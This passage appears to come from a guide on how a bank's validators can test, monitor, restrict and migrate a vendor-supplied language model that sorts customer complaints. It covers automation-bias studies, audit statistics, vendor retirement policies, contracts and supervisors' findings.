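Recent experiments suggest that people often accept wrong AI output, though how often varies widely with the task. In the experiment closest to clerical work at a bank, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025, *Bias in the Loop*) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Workers caught 82% of the errors with a wrong digit and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong cell, but only 31% of those they could recognize only by applying the rules. A missed escalation is more like the last kind, because staff have to apply the bank's policy to recognize it.

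Workers also made fewer corrections when they had to supply the right figure themselves. A bank that asks staff to justify every override in writing may therefore get fewer overrides even if its system is no better. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no consistent difference.

Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly controlled. People's accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without an assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. In an experiment with 359 participants, people followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender,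 study finds* reports that with a small payment and instant feedback, people rejected 42% of wrong answers, up from 20%. Planted errors could give complaints staff some of the instant feedback they rarely get.

Professionals also follow biased AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a European Commission study in which about 1,400 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight is not enough to prevent discrimination. Experience helps somewhat. In an older experiment described in the medical review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.

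Some evidence suggests, however, that human reviewers can catch a model's errors. In the trial described in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented information in 6.5% of a language model's responses. They usually spotted it, and cardiologists who used the model made fewer errors overall. But a doctor working through one patient's case is probably more alert than someone reading the 200th complaint of the day.

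Because these results differ so much, a bank should measure its own catch rate when it can, rather than borrow one from a published study. The same effect could also distort the audit. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two candidate answers helped people when the model was right and gave no significant benefit when it was wrong. The researchers did not find this pattern when people answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers. Auditors could similarly record whether the customer reports a loss or describes unequal treatment before they see the system's decision.

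### Correcting an LLM judge with a small audit

An LLM judge can read every complaint and estimate the share that were mishandled. The bank can then correct that estimate with a small human audit, using prediction-powered inference. Suppose a case counts as mishandled if the system missed an escalation or wrote a seriously misleading summary. The judge reads 10,000 unaudited cases and marks 2.0% as mishandled. Human experts and the judge also both read a separate random sample of 400 cases. The humans mark 16 as mishandled and the judge marks 10. Nine cases are marked by both, seven by the humans only, and one by the judge only.

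The judge therefore found six too few in 400, or 1.5 percentage points, and the method adds this to its figure for the other cases:

$$\hat\theta = \hat p + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(Y_j-\hat Y_j) = 0.020 + \frac{16-10}{400} = 0.035$$

Here *p̂* is the judge's rate on the unaudited cases, *m* is the size of the audit, and *Y* and *Ŷ* are the human and judge verdicts, coded 1 for a mishandled case and 0 otherwise.

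The estimate has two sources of random error, the judge's rate and the correction. The correction is the average of 400 differences, of which seven are +1, one is −1 and the rest are 0. Their variance is 8/400 − (6/400)², or about 0.0198. The margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times 0.98}{10{,}000}+\frac{0.0198}{400}} \approx 0.014$$

The estimate is 3.5%, plus or minus about 1.4 points. The human labels alone would give 4.0%, plus or minus 1.9. To match the narrower margin without a judge, experts would have to read roughly 700 cases instead of 400.

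The gain comes from the judge and the humans disagreeing on only eight cases. If the judge missed most of what the humans found, the estimate would still be right on average, but the judge would add almost no precision. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the human scores is 0.4 or above, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The squared correlation in this example is 0.49.

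The alternative, which Lee and colleagues borrowed from medical testing, corrects the estimate using the judge's two error rates. On these numbers it gives 3.1%, plus or minus 1.7. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than this correction in large samples when the bank chooses the audited cases at random. PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference, also adjusts the weight given to the judge. The best weight here is about 0.85, which gives 3.6% with nearly the same margin.

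All of this depends on assumptions that a bank can easily break. The 400 cases must be a random sample from the same stream of complaints as the 10,000. If the audit deliberately oversampled risky cases, the team must weight each difference by 1/π, where π is the case's probability of selection, before averaging. Both groups must also use the same system and the same judge, with the same judge prompt and version. A correction from last quarter may therefore be wrong after a vendor update.

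The method also assumes the human verdicts are correct. If auditors see the judge's verdict first and tend to agree with it, the measured difference shrinks and the bank will underestimate its errors. The formula for the margin assumes independent cases and a reasonably large sample. With only eight disagreements, the 1.4-point margin is approximate.

### Detecting slow deterioration

A single audit can't show whether performance is getting worse, and month-to-month comparisons will miss a gradual decline. The cumulative-sum chart, which can track errors on a canary set, also works on audit results.

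Suppose the bank audits 400 cases a month and has found over a year that 14 mishandled cases, or 3.5%, is normal. It wants to know if the number rises to 22. The midpoint between them is 18, so a month with 20 mishandled cases adds 2 to the running total.

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishandled cases found | 14 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| Running total | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 9 |

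With the alarm level at 6, the chart signals in month 7. No single month would have been convincing, because a count of 22 or more would occur in about one month in 35 even if nothing had changed. A simpler chart that reacts only to counts three standard deviations above normal would not have signaled until a month reached 26. At this alarm level, the bank should expect a false alarm about once every six years, and a sudden jump to 22 errors a month would take about two months to detect. For fraud and other late outcomes, validators should chart the errors known at a fixed age, such as 30 days, or the newest months will always pull the total down.

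*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring method that combines a few human labels with many judge verdicts in each period. The method calculates a lower limit for the average error rate since launch, and raises an alarm when that limit exceeds the sum of the original error rate, an allowance for uncertainty and a tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level the bank chooses, however long monitoring lasts. In the paper's tests, the method raised alarms sooner than monitoring with human labels alone.

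The drawback of using the average error rate since launch is that it responds slowly to change. If the error rate is 3% for a year and then doubles to 6%, the average takes another six months to rise by one percentage point, even with perfect information. A cumulative-sum chart would react much sooner because the good year would not offset the later errors.

### Was it the vendor, the customers or the policy?

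An alarm doesn't identify the cause. Validators can distinguish a vendor update from a change in what customers write by replaying old complaints and comparing the system with an unchanged challenger. But the bank may also have changed its policy, so an answer that was right in March may be wrong by June. Validators can check for this third cause by having experts relabel a sample of old complaints under today's policy.

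| Check | Vendor changed the model | New kinds of complaint | Bank changed its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run old complaints again | Answers change | Answers stay the same | Answers stay the same |
| Relabel old complaints under today's policy | Labels stay the same | Labels stay the same | Labels change |
| Error rate within each familiar type | Usually changes | Stays the same | Changes where the policy did |

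The last row matters because the overall error rate can rise without the system getting worse at anything. Suppose the system mishandles 20% of fraud complaints and 3% of all others. If fraud grows from 5% of complaints to 15%, the overall error rate rises from 3.9% to 5.6%. More customers are getting bad service, which is still a problem for the bank, but complaining to the vendor won't solve it.

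The causes often overlap. A bank that changes its policy will usually edit the prompt and the retrieved documents on the same day, which changes the answers to old complaints too. Running the old complaints immediately before and after the edit measures its effect. Auditors' judgments can also shift, especially when new staff join. If every audit includes a few old complaints that earlier auditors labeled under the same policy, a sudden drop in agreement with those labels suggests that the auditors have changed rather than the model.

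## What can validators make the bank do when the model cannot be retrained?

Validators can require the bank to change or restrict everything around the vendor's model, and they can refuse to approve its use. Milder actions repair particular faults, while stronger ones keep an unfit system away from customers. How useful this authority is depends mostly on what the bank has prepared. For example, the bank can easily suspend the complaints system if trained staff can sort complaints by hand the next day, but will find it very hard if it has moved them all to other jobs.

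### From a new prompt to a refusal

The table lists the actions from mildest to strongest.

| Action | Who carries it out | What it can fix | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt or retrieved documents | Developers | Unclear instructions, outdated policy | All labeled cases, plus fresh ones |
| Add a filter or rule | Developers | Errors that ordinary software can recognize | The rule's misses and needless flags |
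| Require human review | Head of complaints | Errors that reviewers can spot | Reviewers' catch rate |
| Narrow the use | Head of complaints | Errors concentrated in one type of case | Whether the excluded cases reach staff |
| Switch to a fallback model | Developers and IT | Weaknesses of the current model | The whole system |
| Suspend the system | Head of complaints, or the chief risk officer | Further errors by the system | The manual process, then the whole system before a restart |
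| Refuse approval | Validators | Nothing, but it keeps the system from customers | Whatever the business unit changes before reapplying |

Validators describe the fault, set the standard for the repair and test the result. They shouldn't write the new prompt themselves, because they would then be checking their own work.

Changing the prompt is the easiest repair, but an edit that corrects errors on one type of complaint may cause errors on another. Validators should rerun the whole labeled set to look for new errors. They should also test the fix on fresh complaints, because the developers will have studied the ones the system missed.

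Rules are more predictable but much cruder. A rule can easily send every letter longer than three pages to a person, but it can't pick out veiled allegations of discrimination, which is a large part of why the bank wanted a language model.

Human review can catch some of what the rules miss. In the earlier audit example, the system missed an estimated 110 serious complaints a year, about 60 of them in a group of 12,000 unflagged complaints that looked risky. If staff read that whole group and caught 70% of the misses, they would find 42, and the miss rate would fall from 4.6% to 2.8%. They would have to read nearly 290 complaints for each one they found, so validators should keep planting known errors to check whether staff really catch 70%.

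Narrowing what the system is used for is often the best compromise. If it does badly on complaints in Spanish, the bank can send those to Spanish-speaking staff and keep the system for the rest. Validators then need to test the software that detects the language, since the model will still receive any Spanish complaint mislabeled as English.

A fallback model helps only if validators have already approved it, with its own prompt and test results, and it is available when the bank needs it. An open-weight model hosted by someone else may not be. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced that 16 hosted open-model services, including one for Llama 3.3, would close three months later. A bank could run such a model on its own hardware, but probably not at a day's notice. AWS's *Model lifecycle*, which covers Amazon's Bedrock service, states that once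 AWS has scheduled a model for retirement, customers may lose access after 15 days without using it. The bank should therefore send its standby model a few complaints every week. It could also fall back on its old in-house classifier, which is less accurate but cannot be withdrawn by a vendor.

Suspension means going back to manual sorting. If a trained reader needs four minutes per complaint, 10,000 complaints a month take about 670 hours, or the time of four or five full-time staff. Before approving the system, validators should ask where those people would come from.

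Refusing approval is the only action that validators can carry out entirely by themselves. It works best before launch, when the bank doesn't yet depend on the system. Validators can keep some of this advantage after launch by making every approval expire, for example after twelve months or when the model version is retired, whichever comes first. The business unit then has to request a new approval, whereas under an open-ended approval the validators would have to persuade somebody to switch off a running system.

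### Revalidation triggers

A *revalidation trigger* is an event or threshold, set in advance, that requires a new validation. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's November framework for examiners suggests that before deploying a system, banks may document the circumstances that call for human review or suspension, and that they may reassess each use after a material change. These matters are worth settling early because once one of these circumstances arises, the business unit will usually have a reason to treat it as an exception.

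For the complaints system, the bank might agree to the following. The deadlines are only illustrations.

| Signal | Action | Owner | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary alarm, confirmed by a repeat | Rerun the labeled test cases | Validators | 2 working days |
| Failure on a case the system must always pass | Send that type of complaint to staff | Head of complaints | Same day |
| Audit estimate of the miss rate above 5% | Read all risky unflagged complaints and repair the fault | Head of complaints | Start reading in 5 working days, repair in 30 days |
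| Whole 95% interval above 5%, or an overdue repair | Suspend automatic sorting | Chief risk officer | 48 hours |
| Vendor's retirement notice | Start the migration and retest the fallback | Head of complaints | Plan in 5 working days, test results by day 30, decision by day 42 |
| Vendor withdraws the model at once | Switch to the fallback | IT | 4 hours |
| Bank edits the prompt, documents or filters | Rerun the labeled test cases | Developers, with validators' review | Before release |

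The audit has two thresholds because its estimates are rough. An estimate of 5.5% could easily come from a system whose true miss rate is 4.5%, so it justifies extra reading but not a shutdown. If even the low end of the interval is above 5%, sampling error is unlikely to explain the result.

A missed deadline should also have a consequence agreed in advance, such as the suspension the table sets for an overdue repair. Otherwise the head of complaints could accept the finding, promise a repair and delay it for a year.

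### How much notice do vendors give?

Vendors announce changes such as new versions, altered settings and retirements. A retirement is the hardest to ignore because the bank's system will stop working or start using another model. The table summarizes the policies in OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the lifecycle pages of AWS, Google Cloud (as of March 2026) and Microsoft (as of May 2026).

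| Provider | Notice before retirement | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 for specialized variants; sometimes only 2 weeks for previews | Requests fail, though some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Requests fail |
| Google Cloud (Gemini) | Usually a date set at release, often about a year ahead | Requests fail |
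| Microsoft | A date set at launch, 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Standard deployments switch to another model unless the customer opts out |
| AWS (models launched since September 7, 2026) | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Requests fail, unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's developer |

Providers can shorten these notice periods. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft can order an emergency retirement. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave users of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months' notice, although both had long been generally available. One complaint on OpenAI's developer forum was that the shutdown came "without required notice". Google Cloud gave users of xAI's Grok 4.1 only 43 days. GitHub (2026) announced on July 1 that it would shut its entire GitHub Models service on July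 30. Google Cloud has also postponed one image model's retirement by more than five months, but Microsoft rules out extensions.

The same model can also retire on different dates depending on who sells it. In June 2026, Microsoft listed October 14, 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1, three months before OpenAI's date. Anthropic's dates don't cover the versions of Claude that Amazon and Google run themselves. A bank therefore has to follow the schedule of the company it buys from. Notices usually go to whoever manages the account, who may not know that validators need them. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read, so a short daily script can alert the validators directly.

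A pinned model name protects the bank only until that model is retired. Google Cloud's automatically updated names don't offer this protection, because they switch to each new stable model as soon as it is available. Microsoft's standard deployments can switch when a new default version appears, switch only at retirement, or stop working at retirement. When two GPT-4o versions retired on March 31, 2026, Microsoft moved standard deployments to GPT-5.1. For the complaints system, stopping is safer than running on a model that nobody at the bank has tested, if the software sends unanswered complaints to staff.

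### A migration in 60 days

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic gave 60 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027. It recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. Suppose the complaints system runs on Opus 4.5.

In the first week, the bank finds every system that uses the model, which Anthropic's usage export makes fairly easy. Validators then run all their labeled cases, stress cases and canary prompts through the old version, Opus 4.5, several times and store the answers. After January 22, the bank can no longer run Opus 4.5 to check how it would have handled a particular complaint.

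Developers have until December 11 to adapt the prompt, using only their own practice cases. Opus 5.5 rejects any custom temperature, so a bank that ran the old version at zero can't do the same with the new one. Validators should therefore run each case several times and compare how often the flag changes. They also won't be able to use the B3IT change-detection test, which requires a low temperature. From Gemini 3.6 Flash onward, Google Cloud ignores custom temperatures instead of returning an error, so a bank moving to one of those models could overlook the same problem.

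From December 14 to 23, validators run *regression tests*, which check that what worked before still works. *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* (Nagvekar, 2026) recommends testing the model's behavior and the "application contracts", meaning the formats and commands that the surrounding software expects. If the old model answered "ESCALATE" and the new one answers "Yes, escalate this complaint", a badly written program may treat the complaint as not flagged. The *Gemini migration guide* adds a load test, since a new model that is too slow on a busy Monday could leave complaints unsorted.

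Next comes a paired comparison. Suppose the bank now has 800 labeled serious complaints. The old version missed 24 and the new one misses 20, because it catches 12 that the old one missed and misses 8 that the old one caught. With *b* new misses, *c* new catches and *n* cases, the change in the miss rate and its 95% interval are

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{8-12}{800} \pm \frac{1.96}{800}\sqrt{20-\frac{16}{800}}$$

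The miss rate fell by 0.5 percentage points, with an interval from a fall of 1.6 points to a rise of 0.6. If the bank decided beforehand to accept a rise of up to one point, the new version passes. Its miss rate is 2.5%, with an interval of 1.6% to 3.8%, which is also within the 5% tolerance.

The validators still need to check how many harmless complaints the new version flags. If it flags 13% of them instead of 10%, specialists get about 290 more a month, and somebody has to agree to that. The validators should also read the 8 new misses. If 6 of them are letters longer than three pages, the validators could approve the new version on condition that staff read all long letters until developers have fixed the problem and the fix has passed a new test.

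The bank decides on January 4. If the validators refuse the new version, the bank can keep the old one for only 18 more days. It would then have to use the fallback model, sort manually, or perhaps find a cloud company that keeps Opus 4.5 available longer. The cloud company's version would have its own differences and need its own tests. The bank should therefore start preparing the fallback on the first day, rather than wait for the new version to fail.

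The recommended replacement may also be unavailable where the bank needs it. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, a Google Cloud customer whose data had to stay in Canada found that the recommended models seemed to run only in other locations. Google Cloud made a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, available in Canada on November 9, 2026, but a bank can't count on a local replacement arriving in time.

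### Why does rollback end at retirement?

*Rollback* means returning to the previous version after a release goes wrong. From January 5, the bank sends a tenth of its complaints to the new version, and from January 12 it sends all of them. Until January 22, it can return to the old version within minutes if it has kept that version's prompt, document index, filters and settings together. The plan should name someone who can order a rollback without convening a committee, and say what would justify one, such as a failure on a must-pass case.

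This trial period is good for finding crashes and formatting errors but poor for finding missed escalations, because a tenth of one week's complaints would include only about five serious ones. A version that missed 10% of serious complaints would still have a 59% chance of escalating all five (0.9⁵). The first monthly audit will come after the old version is gone, so validators have to rely mainly on the labeled tests in December.

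After January 22, every request to Opus 4.5 returns an error. The bank never had a copy of the weights, so it cannot restore the model itself. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make old ones available again, but it gives no date. If a serious fault appears in February, the bank can repair the new system, restrict it, switch to the fallback or stop. Validators should therefore rewrite the rollback plan on the day of retirement to remove any instruction to return to the previous version.

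The bank can avoid some of the rush to replace a retiring model by testing replacements before the retirement notice arrives. Anthropic publishes the earliest date each active model could be retired, which for Opus 5.5 is September 22, 2027. If validators tested a likely successor every quarter, they would have less work left when the notice came, and the bank would have a second approved model in the meantime.

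### What can the bank get into its contract?

A good contract would give validators much of what they otherwise have to find out by testing. Teys and Gordon (2026), in *APRA's AI letter*, advise Australian financial firms to look for:

- notice of model updates and of changes in how the vendor handles data;
- rights to audit and inspect;
- deadlines for reporting incidents;
- exit terms that let the firm leave and take its materials with it.

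The update clause should cover changes such as a tighter filter, a new hidden prompt or less precise weights, because a promise to announce "new models" wouldn't include them. The exit clause should cover continued access during a migration as well as the return of data. The bank also has to use its rights. Teys and Gordon, lawyers at MinterEllison, doubt that a firm with a good contract it never enforces would satisfy the Australian supervisor.

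Banks often can't get these terms. Teys and Gordon report hearing from clients that the major language-model vendors won't negotiate them. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Third Party Risk Management* (2026), based on discussions with banks, technology companies and regulators, found that banks frequently lack the bargaining power to get information, audit rights or contractual protections from dominant vendors, particularly in cloud computing and AI. Small and mid-sized banks have the most trouble.

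This evidence is fairly weak. The association represents banks and wants examiners to stop criticizing them for failing to obtain what vendors won't sell, so it has an interest in describing vendors as unwilling to negotiate. Neither the association nor Teys and Gordon count how many banks asked for an audit right or how many got one. Still, two sources in different countries describe the same problem, and it is easy to believe that a bank with $5 billion in assets can't dictate terms to OpenAI.

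Supervisors' rules give banks some leverage over vendors. Participants in the association's discussions said that pointing to specific passages in the American guidance on third parties helped when vendors resisted. In May they worried that a shorter, more general text would weaken their position, and in September the agencies proposed replacing the guidance with a less process-driven version. In Australia, the binding standard CPS 230 requires certain terms in contracts with important suppliers, so a bank there can truthfully tell a vendor that those terms are mandatory.

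If the vendor still refuses, the validators should record each missing contract term and any control that replaces it. Daily canary tests partly make up for a missing update notice, and keeping its own copies of prompts, logs and test cases makes it easier for the bank to switch vendors. There is no good substitute for a timely incident report. Without one, if a fault at the vendor corrupts a few answers, the bank may never learn which customers to contact.

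### Is a veto empty when there is only one vendor?

A skeptic could say that most of this authority exists only on paper. The Consumer Bankers Association writes that banks "cannot credibly threaten to take their business elsewhere". Suppose the complaints system has run for two years, the staff who used to sort complaints have left, and every other system at the bank uses the same vendor. The validators find a miss rate of 9% and demand suspension. Senior managers will accept the 9% because suspending the system would leave 10,000 complaints a month unread, and the validators may not demand suspension the next time they find a problem.

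This objection is serious, and no policy wording can answer it. But the problem comes more from the bank's failure to prepare than from renting a model. The managers overruled the validators because suspending the model would have been worse than continuing to use it, and the bank can change that. If it had kept five people trained to sort complaints, or a second model ready, suspension would have meant some expense and a few difficult weeks. The validators could then credibly demand a suspension, and they would probably have to do so less often.

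The substitute has to work in practice. Australia's supervisor, APRA, found several firms that relied heavily on one AI provider and had never tested a way to stop using it. Teys and Gordon suggest asking whether staff could return to manual work within 48 hours, using existing people and written procedures. Before GitHub closed its model service, it ran short planned outages so that customers would notice what still depended on it. A bank could test its substitute the same way, by switching off the complaints system for one day each quarter and checking whether the complaints still get sorted. If they don't, validators have a finding they can act on before an emergency.

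Limits on use help because they give managers an option short of switching the system off. Managers who would never do that may readily agree to stop using it for discrimination complaints, at least where customers identify them on the form. The validators can also limit the bank's dependence on the system from the start, for example by approving it for only half of all complaints until the fallback has passed its test, which keeps experienced staff in place to handle the other half.

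The Consumer Bankers Association also argues for "circuit breakers", controls that let a bank detect a failure, isolate the system and switch to another provider or to manual work. It claims that a bank with tested circuit breakers and good monitoring manages risk better than one with extensive validation documents and no plan for failure. That is plausible for outages, which everybody notices. But missed escalations come to light mainly through the validators' tests and audits, so the bank needs that work to know when to use a circuit breaker.

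Having a tested substitute doesn't fully restore the validators' veto. The fallback may share many of the first model's errors, and it may run on the same cloud, so one failure could disable both. For a general assistant that thousands of employees use all day, no manual alternative is realistic, and validators can only restrict particular uses. If the bank can't stop using a model, the validators should say so in writing, estimate how many customers are affected, and ask a named senior manager to accept the risk for a fixed period. Having to sign for a specific figure, such as 18 missed serious complaints a month, gives that manager a strong reason to pay for a fallback.

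## What have supervisors found in practice?

Supervisors have found that many financial firms adopted AI faster than they learned to check it. Few of the large Australian firms examined in late 2025 had continuous validation or a tested way to leave a vendor, and some British firms had rated AI models as simpler than their own policies allowed. The published evidence is limited, because most of it comes from small groups of unnamed firms and much of it concerns older kinds of machine learning rather than language models.

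### Who examined what?

The most critical review comes from APRA, which supervises Australia's banks, insurers and pension funds. It examined some of the largest, then sent a letter to all of them in April 2026 (APRA, 2026). In Britain, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (PRA, 2025), a set of slides the PRA presented to 21 firms in October 2025, describes weaknesses the PRA had seen. The Bank of England, which the PRA is part of, published a summary in February 2026 of what firms had told it at three other meetings.

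The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, held workshops with 13 of them and published the results in *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025). Two earlier reports are MAS's *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which includes a short account of a review by the OCC.

| Review | Period | Firms | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
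| APRA | Late 2025 | Selected large banks, insurers and pension trustees, number not given | "Deep-dive" by the supervisor |
| PRA | 2025 | Number not given | Governance review, including a comparison of policies with lists of models |
| Bank of England | Late 2025 | Banks and insurers, number not given | Firms' opinions, recorded without names |
| ECB | May to August 2025 | 13 banks in nine countries | One meeting of three to four hours with each bank |
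| MAS | Mid-2024 | Selected banks, number not given | Thematic review to collect good practices |
| GAO | November 2023 to May 2025 | Four deposit-taking institutions and 24 other organizations, including regulators | Interviews and documents |
| OCC, as reported by GAO | 2019 to 2023 | Seven large banks | Supervisory review focused on AI |

These reviews don't deserve equal weight. The PRA could compare two sets of documents, so its finding about ratings is hard to dispute. The ECB relied on the banks' own accounts and warned readers not to treat the results as a supervisory assessment. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) add in *AI's impact on banking* that the sample is too small to generalize from. For credit scoring, however, it is more representative than its size suggests, because the ten participants that used AI for credit scoring were about two-thirds of all the large banks that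 had reported using it that way.

MAS was looking for good practices to share, so its paper shows what the better banks did but not how often others fell short. APRA was looking for problems, and its letter is the most relevant to rented models, but it gives no counts, so "few" firms could mean two out of eight or ten out of forty.

The ECB's workshops are of limited help with rented language models because they covered credit scoring and fraud detection, and none of the 13 banks used generative AI for either. But banks have been adopting it quickly for other work. By November 2026, 85% of ECB-supervised banks used it, according to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) reported in February, from unnamed sources, that the ECB was running workshops specifically on generative AI. Findings from those would be much more useful to a validator reviewing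 the complaints system.

### Models that escape scrutiny

Banks usually tier their models, rating each for importance and complexity, and the rating determines how closely validators examine the model. The PRA found that some firms' tiering policies contradicted their model inventories. In its example, the policy rates every AI model as at least medium in complexity, but the inventory lists some as low.

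In the United States, an OCC review of seven banks had found a related problem. Some banks had classified AI models as low risk, which GAO notes can mean less frequent evaluation and looser governance. But many of the seven managed the risks of their AI models satisfactorily, and the OCC issued no formal demands for correction. Most of the review took place before banks had begun building on large language models.

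An AI system rated low risk can skip independent validation. One bank in MAS's review required independent validation of all its AI. Most of the others required it only for higher-risk AI and used peer review for the rest, typically by another development team in the same unit. If the head of complaints rates the complaints system as low risk because it only sorts letters, the validators may never review it.

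Some of these ratings may be deliberately wrong. In October 2025, the consultancy Oliver Wyman held a meeting with heads of model risk from 10 banks and building societies, who discussed firms' incentives to classify or declassify models to control the workload. The consultancy's summary of this private conversation doesn't prove that any firm did so, but validators would be wise to check the ratings themselves rather than accept the business unit's.

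The PRA also warned that using identical techniques in many countries or portfolios can create more total risk than the individual ratings suggest. Its slides cover AI and machine learning in general and don't mention language models, but the warning applies even more strongly to language models supplied by a vendor. If 30 minor systems run on the same vendor model, one bad update can damage all of them on the same day.

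Some uses never reach the inventory. APRA found staff using AI tools outside approved controls. In many cases, firms relied on written policies or later checks instead of technical blocks. These firms can't be sure that staff use a general assistant only for casual drafting.

### How often do firms check their models?

APRA found that few firms had continuous validation or monitoring that would promptly reveal drift, bias or failing controls. In Britain, firms often told the PRA that how often they monitored a model depended on its tier, but their policies mostly set no numerical limits. A policy that requires "regular" monitoring of the complaints system is hard to enforce, because nobody can show that the business unit has broken it.

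The PRA suggested that six months between checks may be too long for models that recalibrate themselves on new data. None of the ECB's 13 banks let a model keep learning after deployment, but a vendor's update to a rented model can have much the same effect. Suppose an update raises the share of serious complaints a model misses from 5% to 10% the day after a check. A bank that receives 200 serious complaints a month would miss an extra 60 before the next check six months later.

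APRA also criticized firms for relying on "point in time and sample based" methods, which it considers ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade. It is right about point-in-time testing, because a single test before launch can't reveal what a vendor does six months later. Its objection to sampling is less convincing, because an audit of missed escalations has to rely on samples.

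The samples may well be too small. A random 400 complaints would contain about eight serious ones, and a system that missed 10% of serious complaints would still have a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of catching all eight. A bank could meet a demand for "continuous validation" with a dashboard that refreshes every hour but contains no new labels, and the bank would learn very little from it about missed escalations.

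The PRA also suggests tracking small changes that add up. Suppose developers edit the prompt ten times in a year, and each edit raises the miss rate by 0.3 percentage points. In a test on 400 serious complaints, each edit would cause about one extra miss, which nobody would notice. Together the edits would raise the miss rate from 3% to 6%. Validators can catch this by comparing each new version with the one they originally approved, as well as with the previous one.

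MAS gives a more favorable picture than the PRA. It wrote that all the banks it reviewed paid significant attention to monitoring and generally compared results with thresholds set during development and validation. Some had an early-warning level and separate levels for retraining or rebuilding the model, though a retraining threshold doesn't help with a model the bank can't retrain. MAS's picture may be more favorable as much because it was looking for good examples as because the two countries' banks really differ.

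### Can firms explain their models, and do they need to?

According to the PRA, explanation tools such as SHAP and LIME assume that a model's inputs are unrelated, which is rarely true. Income and credit limit, for example, usually rise together. A credit model could rely on either and make almost the same predictions, so a tool may identify the wrong one as the reason for a prediction. It may also test the model on combinations of inputs that rarely occur, such as a very low income with a very high credit limit.

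The PRA's slides compare the input rankings from four such methods, each applied to four kinds of model, with a known true ranking. Only 5 of the 16 combinations put the most important input first. The PRA concluded that these tools are likely to mislead people about how a model behaves.

This test used numerical data, and the PRA did not repeat it on text. The problem probably also applies to text, because the words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. A tool that deletes words from a complaint one at a time will produce many sentences no customer would write, and the model's output on those is weak evidence of how it processes real complaints. Realistic changes, such as a different category label, are a better test.

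According to the Bank of England's summary, several participants said the traditional approach to validation would not be sustainable as generative AI and agents spread. They thought the emphasis on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs was no longer tenable, or at least not fully effective, for increasingly complex models. Several wanted risk management to focus more on testing, monitoring and setting guardrails around whole systems.

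*Technology is neutral, governance is not* (Machado, 2026) takes nearly the opposite position. Machado, who represents the ECB on its Supervisory Board, argued that a bank cannot truly control a model unless it can explain the model's behavior "in terms that are meaningful for decision-making". If this means tracing the steps inside the model, no bank controls a rented language model. But testing can provide much of the explanation if a bank only needs to know what kinds of complaint the system misses and which changes to the input affect its decisions.

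The firms are right about the inner workings of rented models, but they have an obvious interest in dropping a requirement they can't meet. They want supervisors to judge them on testing and monitoring instead, which is the kind of work supervisors found weak. The PRA had just told British firms that their monitoring policies lacked numerical limits. Firms that propose this alternative should be able to produce their test results.

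At the ECB's workshops, most of the 13 banks said they could explain in detail how their AI reached decisions, but the ECB found no shared understanding of what explainability meant. Singh and colleagues add that a few banks seemed to lack full transparency about how some of their models worked. The banks had built most of these models themselves, so the problem is probably worse with models supplied by vendors.

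### What do firms know about their vendors?

APRA found little evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes in how vendors handle data. Some firms depended heavily on one provider for several uses, and few had tested a way to replace a critical provider.

The banks that MAS reviewed in 2024 seem to have been further ahead. Most had set up processes for vendors to notify them of version updates. But MAS noted that a vendor may not tell customers about changes it considers immaterial, and some banks had responded with a contract clause requiring notice of any upcoming change. The clause is worth having because a change the vendor sees as routine maintenance, such as a slightly stricter filter, may matter a great deal to the bank.

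The reviews' findings on fallbacks also seem to conflict. MAS reported that all its banks generally had contingency plans for AI and regularly reviewed and tested them. In the ECB's workshops on fraud detection, few banks had explicit procedures for an AI failure. The two supervisors asked about different things, which explains part of the difference. Many of the plans that MAS saw covered technology in general, and a plan for a broken server is not much help when the system is running normally but making the wrong decisions.

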